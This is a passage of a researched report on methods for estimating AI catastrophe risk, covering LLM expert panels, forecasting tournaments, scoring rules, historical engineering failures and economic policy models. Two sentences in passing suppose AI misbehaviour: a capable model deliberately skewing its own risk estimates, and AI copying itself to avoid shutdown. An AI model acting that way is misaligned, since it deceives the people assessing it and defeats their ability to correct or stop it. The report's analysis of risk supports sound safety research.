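All of these approaches need more expert judgment than is easy to get. The reactor industry had the same problem, and an assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose replacing the expert panel with language models. They give five copies of a model different expert roles and run them through the rounds of a Delphi study.

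To test the accuracy of such panels, Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how well AI systems had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the scores of other systems. Panels made from two leading models of 2025 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores was off by 12 to 20 points. The panels lost this accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so they had been relying on prior knowledge of them. In separate comparisons, the models agreed with human experts on most quantities. They disagreed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain.

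These are good results for estimating the intermediate steps of a cyberattack model, but they don't carry over to catastrophe. Someone can look up a benchmark score afterward, and the panels had many similar scores to compare it with. Neither is true of the probability that AI disempowers humanity. Even on the easier task, the models' stated uncertainty was a poor guide, because the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, because the tool estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A sufficiently capable model might even deliberately skew its answers.

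### What the 2026 workshop left unresolved

Jackson and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Several of its authors had developed the methods it compares, which makes what they say about the weaknesses more convincing. Participants named validation as one of the least developed parts of the field.

Modelers usually validate a risk model by comparing its output with what happened, as an insurer can do with a flood model and flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the models. The workshop did not settle what evidence would justify using a model that nobody can check this way.

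One substitute it discussed is to vary the inputs and see how much the result changes. If a large change in one input barely affects the total, an error in that input matters less. If small changes greatly alter the conclusion, as they do with Carlsmith's premises, a single figure is misleading. These tests show where a model is fragile, but a stable model can still leave out an important branch.

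Researchers can also test one step of a causal model at a time. For example, they can ask novices to complete a hacking task with and without an AI system, then compare the difference in results with the difference assumed in the model. This is probably the most useful proposal, because it replaces an opinion with a measurement. It works for steps that people can safely rehearse, such as writing attack code, but nobody can run a trial of the step from a trillion dollars in damage to the disempowerment of humanity, which Carlsmith gave a 40% probability.

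The participants were also uneasy about the data. Benchmarks show that an ability exists, but not how often people will use it or with what effect. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom show what the AI contributed. Participants doubted that forecasters without technical knowledge could estimate how much a given ability helps with one step of an attack, and few experts know both the field and AI.

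The problem of dependence between inputs remains largely unsolved. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Most current models assume no correlations, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Including the correlations requires more numbers, which may be as uncertain as the problem they are meant to fix. For this reason, some participants preferred simple models to detailed ones.

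Because analysts can model only some possible scenarios, the workshop concluded that many current methods may produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help decide which danger to tackle first, but it can't show that a system is safe. The models also go out of date quickly. Participants didn't agree on how often to update them, though most thought that events such as the release of a much more capable AI system should prompt a revision regardless of schedule.

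The closest thing to a consensus was that the field should build several models and compare them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most, which may be all a decision-maker needs. However, if both models take their numbers from the same benchmarks and the same few experts, their results can match because of a shared mistake. Ord and colleagues' reasoning about the collider applies here too, since a second argument makes up for possible flaws in the first only to the extent that the two are independent.

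## Whether forecasters can be tested and what averaging adds

If nobody can check an AI risk model against outcomes, it may still be possible to check the track records of the people who supply its numbers. Most people don't understand how weather models work, but they trust meteorologists because they have a fair idea of how often forecasts are right. A forecaster with a good record on hundreds of other questions might deserve similar trust about AI, and the average of many such forecasters' estimates might deserve more.

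### Grading a probability

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and a dry day as 0. The forecaster gets 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In this example, it is −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry, and the best possible score is zero.

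Both rules are *proper*, which means forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the chance of rain is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Forecasting either 60% or 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.20.

The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank the same forecasters differently when events are rare. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an earthquake with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. Because the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, a forecaster who gives the earthquake a probability of zero scores better on average than one who gives it more than 0.2%. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so if the earthquake happens, the forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinitely bad score that no later success can offset.

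### The perfect forecaster and the cautious one

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no scoring rule adequately penalizes people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and F and G forecast different sets of events. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each must forecast around a hundred million events before F has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

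Their conclusion is right for that set-up and, if anything, understated. They worked in orders of magnitude, and keeping the constants raises the figures to about two billion and two trillion. The figures are so large because F's advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck on which events each forecaster gets and how those events turn out.

But tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, so most of the luck cancels when forecasters are compared. An upset hurts F's and G's scores equally. Serafini and colleagues compare earthquake models by the difference in their scores on shared events, and the same approach works for F and G. The calculation that follows is this report's own.

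Call G's floor e, which is 0.01 here. For any event with a true probability above e, the two forecasts are identical, so the scores can differ only on events below it. On an event with a true probability p below e, F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is

p × ln(p/e) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))

Averaged over all questions, including the ones where F and G tie, this comes to about e²/4 per question. The variance of the advantage is also about e²/4. After N questions, F's expected lead is therefore N × e²/4, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that number. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

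N × e²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × e²/4), which gives N ≈ 10.8/e²

With a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions. The same steps for the Brier score give 8.1/e², or about 81,000 questions, so it is no longer the worse of the two on shared questions.

F and G tie on the 99% of those 108,000 questions with true probabilities above the floor, so those questions don't help tell them apart. An organizer who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 10.8/e questions, or 1,080.

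The formula above assumes that enough events happen for the bell curve to apply, but among 1,080 events with an average probability of half a percent, only about five will. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that when people compare forecasts of extreme outcomes, such as a bank's worst daily losses, the real sample size is the number of days on which the loss exceeded a forecast. A more exact calculation gives F a 93% chance of leading G after 1,080 low-probability questions. Reaching 95% takes about 1,400 such questions, or 140,000 from the full mix. Being statistically confident that F is better, rather than just seeing F ahead, would take several times as many.

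Coelho documents a further problem with short records. When extreme losses are scarce, a standard statistical test tends to favor the less cautious forecaster, even if the other is better. On seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results favoring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favoring the more cautious one. Something similar would happen to F and G. In a set of 100 questions from below the floor, there is a 61% chance that none of the events happens. In that case whoever gave the lower numbers wins, so a reckless forecaster who halved every small probability would beat F.

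Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who is good at everyday questions but overestimates one-in-a-million risks by orders of magnitude. If that forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events of this kind, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that result. The same test needs about 30,000 events to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Their claim that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong, at least when there are many such risks to test forecasts on.

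Statisticians have a related dispute about forecasts of quantities such as flood heights. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong in the tail. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that the same is true of ordinary features such as the variance, and that any rule can judge a forecast only where there are data. The second explanation fits AI catastrophe better, because the scoring rules work well enough but there are no outcomes to score the forecasts against.

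### From other questions to this one

An organizer could probably find 1,400 independent rare events to test forecasters on, such as floods, bankruptcies and equipment failures. The results would show who estimates small probabilities well. The test could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and a forecast for 2100 can't be scored for decades if it doesn't.

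Relying on a forecaster's record in other areas assumes that the skill carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who predicts elections very accurately and then says that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe the claim about aliens, because elections and alien landings have so little in common. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says in its review of earlier research that superforecasters in one domain are not necessarily as good in others, and that experts often forecast poorly even in their own field.

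*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and they had given very little probability to the actual result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The report proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones between six months and two years away. These would identify people who are good at predicting what AI systems will be able to do, which is one part of the question about catastrophe.

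In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue against Tetlock that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk and that forecasting tournaments don't suit the methods designed for it, such as extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest floods or losses on record. But extreme value theory also needs a record of large events, and the record for AI is small. Freitas-Groff tried to fit curves to fatal AI incidents with only a few dozen cases.

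### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that never resolve. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Organizers can score the predictions without knowing the true answer because they use the other team's median in its place.

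Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other might agree on a convenient answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the serious modeling, and believes that serious modeling leads everyone to the same number, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

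The method therefore depends on at least one forecaster being reliably diligent, and on diligent forecasters reaching similar estimates. In their formal model, Karger and colleagues also assume that each person's research produces an estimate scattered evenly around the truth. They discuss how the method could fail if forecasters copy a bias they expect the other team to have, do little work, collude with a friend on the other team, or withhold information that the other team lacks. A large team is less likely to lack such information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

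A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. They answered ten questions, on topics such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19, that would resolve by the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The Brier group beat the control group by 0.19 standard deviations, the reciprocal group by 0.18, and the 17 superforecasters by 0.53. On a second measure, which assessed the full range of each forecast as well as its midpoint, the reciprocal group's median was somewhat worse than the Brier group's.

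That is good evidence that people work about as hard when the prize depends on a panel's opinion. But anyone could look up share prices and weather forecasts, so working harder brought people closer to the truth. The 2022 tournament applied reciprocal scoring to existential risk, where Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more work has this effect. They also point out that future participants can easily copy its published medians. Someone who enters a rerun can look up the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100, which was 0.38%, change it slightly and expect to score well. And if both teams overestimate the risk by five percentage points, the best strategy is to do the same.

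Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, present reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. They also argue that forecasting would be worthwhile even if its gains were modest and extended only one to five years ahead.

### What became of the 2022 forecasts

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

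Nearly everyone underestimated AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

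Multiplying the ratios in the four rows implies that the experts gave this set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This overstates the experts' advantage because multiplying treats the questions as independent. All four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

But the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. Neither group beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about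 unlikely events that didn't happen.

The Institute found that participants' accuracy on short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk, including AI. If the most accurate forecasters had been clearly more or less worried than the others, that would have been some reason to favor their estimates. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

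Narayanan and Kapoor make a common argument that if we trust either group's estimates of AI risk, it should be the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters beat domain experts. This tournament weakens that argument, because the superforecasters did not beat the domain experts and did worse than them on AI progress. Someone who misjudges the speed of progress may still be right about the danger, but many skeptics' low estimates for this century rest partly on expecting slow progress.

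The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The adversarial collaboration had a question closer to catastrophe, about whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says the skeptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

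### Two records of rare failure

Engineers had estimated the probability of some disasters before they happened. The Space Shuttle is the best-known case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that NASA's managers told the inquiry into the loss of *Challenger* that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gives NASA's estimate before the accident as one in 10,000. An early analysis by Weatherwax put the risk at one in 35.

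NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about one in 68 flights. The last column below shows how likely two or more losses would have been if each figure were the true risk on every flight.

| Estimate | Risk of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers' stated aim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| NASA before *Challenger* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
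| Engineers, to Feynman | about 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 90% |

Two accidents were enough to rule out the official figures, but not to choose between the engineers and Weatherwax. The risk also changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model to estimate the risk at each stage. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell mostly after the accidents had revealed them. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that this analysis puts the risk on the first flight at one in 12. That figure also comes from a model and may be too high, since at that risk the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, as happened before *Challenger*, was only 12%.

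NASA produced its low figures without careful analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the accident partly to the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." But Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed assessment before the 25th flight would have put the risk at only about a fifth of its true level, because assessors would have counted only the causes they knew about.

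The 1975 Reactor Safety Study made a far more careful estimate, using fault trees and event trees to put the chance of a reactor core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so for a while the observed rate was ten times the prediction.

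Three accidents are a small sample, and even if the study's figure had been right, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more in that time. The study also assessed American reactors, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States. The causes of the accidents are more informative than the ratio. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew about. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had left out, and at Chernobyl operators took actions that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. If only Fukushima is counted, the rate is one in 15,000, close to the study's prediction.

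Rockets show the same pattern. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, built in a great hurry, the initial risk from all causes was about ten times the risk from known ones. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. Delta had almost no gap because it was based on the older Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches and exposed many of the faults. Across these programs, the total risk halved after about 40 flights as engineers fixed the faults that flights revealed. Engineers could not learn this way from an AI catastrophe large enough to prevent further attempts.

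Multiplying estimates of AI risk by four or ten to correct for this history might make sense for a causal model that adds up known routes to disaster, because such a model leaves out the same kind of thing that the reactor study did. But an overall judgment such as Hubinger's may already include a large allowance for the unknown, so it shouldn't be multiplied this way. Multiplying a 30% estimate by four would also give 120%, which is not a valid probability.

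### Three ways to take an average

A group of forecasters may have earned special trust about AI catastrophe even if no individual has. In the check on the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a far larger gap than the one between experts and superforecasters.

Different ways of combining forecasts can give very different answers. Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The mean is about 26% and the median is 10%. The *geometric mean of odds* is calculated by converting each probability to odds (10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111), multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. Converted back to a probability, the result is about 8%.

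| Rule | Combined estimate | If the lowest answer were one in a million | If the highest answer were 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26.2% | 26.2% | 28.2% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.8% | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The same five people could therefore produce an overall estimate of one in four, one in ten or one in thirteen. The choice of rule also determines whose opinion matters most. The mean can't fall below 18% if one person says 90%, whatever the other four say, but it barely changes if the most skeptical person says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. That same change lowers the geometric mean of odds substantially, and an answer of exactly 0 or 100% makes it unusable. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. This is why the 2023 survey of AI researchers could truthfully report either 5%, its median, or 16.2%, its mean.

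The mean is right for someone who thinks one of the five is correct but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds treats new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the mean would rise by only about a third. The median is safest when some answers may be jokes, typing errors or misreadings of the question. None of these reasons is decisive for AI catastrophe, so a study should state its rule for combining answers before it collects them and publish the individual estimates with the result.

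All three rules also keep the result within the range of the answers, but the right result is sometimes outside it. Suppose a patient starts with a 50% chance of having a disease, and two doctors using independent tests each arrive at 80%. Together the tests imply 94%, but all three rules give 80%. Forecasters of AI risk mostly read the same papers and watch the same systems, so agreement between them adds much less evidence than a second independent test does.

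### Shared errors and their direction

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Suppose a shared error raises every estimate by ten percentage points, and each person's own error moves it about twenty points up or down. A single estimate will typically be off by about 22 points, the average of a hundred by 10.2, and the average of a million by 10, so asking more than a hundred people adds almost nothing.

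In many fields, outcomes eventually expose an error that forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if election forecasters were all biased toward incumbents, a few elections would make the bias obvious. No similar series of outcomes can expose a shared error in forecasts of extinction, so the debate over whether those forecasts are too high or too low relies on indirect evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high, partly because of the same self-selection that affects the surveys. They say a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community, and they suspect that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. The resolved tournament questions give their view some support, since forecasters did worse on them than they would have by assuming that nothing would change.

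They also argue, less convincingly, that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report a number near the top of it, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should say 1%, and should also bet at those odds. That figure correctly summarizes what the person believes, even though it is much higher than one in a million.

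Other evidence suggests that expert estimates may be too low. Builders of space shuttles and nuclear reactors underestimated the risks, largely because they did not anticipate what would go wrong. Superforecasters, who give the lowest estimates of AI risk, were also the most surprised by AI progress. Splitting an argument into many premises also tends to lower the final estimate. But the engineering cases are famous because something failed. Disasters that experts feared but that never happened get less attention, and a fair test of expert pessimism would have to count them too.

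Self-selection is a stronger objection to the 25% median from AI safety leaders than to the superforecasters' 0.38%, while the forecasting record on AI progress is a stronger objection to the superforecasters' figure. Taking both objections seriously would bring the two estimates closer together, but it wouldn't determine what the right estimate is. Karger, who led the research on the tournament, says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

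Narayanan and Kapoor mention downward bias only in a footnote and set it aside, because they place the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions on AI. Price places it on those who dismiss the risk. He argues that the worse the possible outcome, the stronger the case needed to dismiss it, and that people who do so should first ask how likely they are to be wrong. Both arguments are about which mistake would do more harm, so they don't help determine whether 5% is too high or too low.

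## Choosing a policy when the probability is unreliable

A government that can't tell whether an estimate of 5% is too high or too low may still be able to choose a policy, because some policies are worth adopting whether the probability is 1% or 20%. It needs to know the lowest probability at which a policy is worth adopting.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a loss L has probability p, and a policy costing C would remove a fraction f of that risk. The expected loss without the policy is p × L, and the policy lowers it by f × p × L. The benefit equals the cost at the *break-even probability*:

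p* = C / (f × L)

For example, a $50 smoke alarm that halves the chance of a $200,000 fire breaks even if that chance is 1 in 2,000 without the alarm. A homeowner who thinks the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 should buy the alarm and doesn't need a better estimate.

The same calculation works for AI. To use invented costs, a policy might cost $100 billion and remove 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. If each death counts as a loss of $1 million, the total loss is $800 trillion. The policy then breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.125%.

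That is between the two median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey for a catastrophe of about this size by 2030, which were 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Expected loss without the policy | $640 billion | $8 trillion |
| Reduction in expected loss | $64 billion | $800 billion |
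| Net gain after paying $100 billion | −$36 billion | $700 billion |

The policy is not justified under slow progress but is easily justified under rapid progress, so the decision depends on how likely each scenario is. The possible gain is nearly twenty times the possible loss, so if these were the only two scenarios, a 5% chance of rapid progress would be enough to justify the policy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall risk estimate for 2030 as 0.3%, which is also above the break-even level of risk.

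The other inputs are no more reliable than the forecasts. US agencies value an American life at about $10 million. At that value, the break-even probability falls to 0.0125%, and the policy passes in both scenarios. With the original value of a life, but with the policy removing only 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises to 1.25%, and the policy fails in both. A tenfold error in f affects the result as much as a tenfold error in p, though the public argument has been almost entirely about p.

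### The difference a policy makes

The policy lowers the probability by f × p. To pay for itself, it must lower it by at least C / L, whatever the starting probability. In the example, that is 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. Spending money to reduce a risk is therefore not justified if nobody can reduce it, however high it is, but a low risk may justify a lot of spending if a cheap measure would halve it.

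A policy can reduce a less probable risk by more than it reduces a more probable one. For the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports that, if nothing changes, the probability of catastrophe is 18% from the concentration of power and 16.6% from competition between developers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the estimate for competition fell to about 7% with mitigation, while the concentration of power was one of five risks that stayed above 10%. The experts therefore expected mitigation to reduce the risk from competition by more.

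A single forecast can hide how much a policy would reduce the risk, because forecasters take into account what they expect governments to do. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course for Earth, and everyone expects governments to launch a mission to deflect it. A good forecaster might put the chance of impact at 1%. That estimate is low because the forecaster expects the mission to go ahead, so a finance minister would be wrong to treat it as a reason to cancel the mission.

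The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A forecaster might put the risk at 2% if governments do nothing and 0.1% if they regulate, and be 95% sure that they will regulate. The overall forecast is then 0.195%. Regulation lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points, nearly ten times the overall forecast, so the low forecast is no argument against regulating. Real forecasts contain similar assumptions. Some LEAP forecasters, for example, expect that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting.

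Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, add that an estimate can change the outcome it describes. If people overestimate a danger, they do more to prevent it and so make it less likely. Unless the forecaster says otherwise, Rowe and Beard take an estimate to assume that people's commitment to reducing the risk will stay about the same as when the estimate was made. This convention is sensible, but it helps only if the forecaster also followed it.

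"No action" is easy to define for an asteroid but not for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable partly so they can sell them, and a world without any such work is hardly realistic. Forecasters can instead compare specific policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, and the Institute sees such conditional forecasts as a way to study policies as well.

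Conditional forecasts need careful wording. Governments are most likely to impose strict rules when AI looks dangerous, so catastrophe could be more common with strict rules than without them, even if the rules help. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home because they are sicker to begin with. A legislator needs to know what would happen if a government adopted a rule and nothing else about the situation were different.

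### What economists have calculated

AI may also make people much richer, and a policy that delays it gives up some of that wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), models this trade-off for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The model values a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption. With a 1% yearly risk, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, while the expected loss of life is equivalent to 1% × 6, or 6%, of a year's consumption, so the extra year is worth having. With a 2% risk, the loss rises to 12%, which is more than the gain, so it is best to stop at once.

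As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so even at a 1% risk the cost eventually reaches 10%. How soon this happens depends on *risk aversion*, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while with a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so well-being has an upper limit.

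With a coefficient of 1, Jones's society should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a 33% total chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total chance of 4%. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He chose them to show how sharply the answer can change with a difference in risk that no forecaster can measure.

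In a second version, the AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when people start using it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) addresses a similar question by comparing two worlds. In one, humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or raises growth to as much as 40%. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in each model, using 30% growth and a 3% discount rate for Growiec and Prettner.

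| Risk aversion | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

The middle column adds the assumption that AI halves the yearly death rate, for instance by curing cancer. The acceptable risk then rises steeply, because the ceiling on well-being limits the benefit of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. With growth alone, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% at a coefficient of 2.

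Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, which gives their headline limit of 0.28% (misprinted in one passage as 0.0028%). This is far below most p(doom) figures in public debate. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would avoid AI of this kind unless it was almost completely safe.

Their limit depends heavily on how far above subsistence they assume people live. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This figure appears to come from dividing a yearly income in dollars by a minimum of one dollar. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have 99.5% of the maximum possible well-being, so AI could add almost nothing to it. The assumption also makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six.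 Using Jones's value in their formula raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk altogether. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption forever, even at a risk aversion of 1. This result is more robust, since using Jones's value of life would lower it only to 80%. It is also less extreme than it sounds, because with consumption growing by 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% of it would be back at today's level in about seven years.

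In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

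How much of that $100,000 to spend depends on how much the money can reduce the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which is removable in principle. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. If the starting risk is 0.1%, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. The best budget is also zero if the starting risk is 1% but the spending is only a fifth as effective.

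Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. Each run finds the best budget for someone who knows the true inputs, so the zeros don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that a government should spend nothing. A government has to choose a single budget without knowing the inputs, and spending something is better on average across them. The results also depend on the ranges Jones chose. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2%, and an economist who drew it from 0 to 0.1% would get zero in most runs.

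None of these budgets includes benefits to future generations, so even people who care only about those alive today could have good reason to spend heavily if they accept a risk near 1% and believe the money would reduce it.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Similarly, if L grows without limit in the break-even formula, p* falls to zero and every policy passes, however expensive it is and however little it helps.

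Counting future people comes close to this. If the analyst counts a trillion future lives and values each at $1 million, the $100 billion policy breaks even at a probability of one in a million. With a thousand trillion lives, it breaks even at one in a billion. No forecaster can tell such probabilities from zero, so the decision would depend on how many unborn people the analyst chose to count.

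The same reasoning supports opposite policies. A ban on advanced AI might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, perhaps because people lack a vaccine that AI would have designed. If L is large enough, avoiding that chance also justifies enormous spending. The choice between banning AI and building it would then depend on two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

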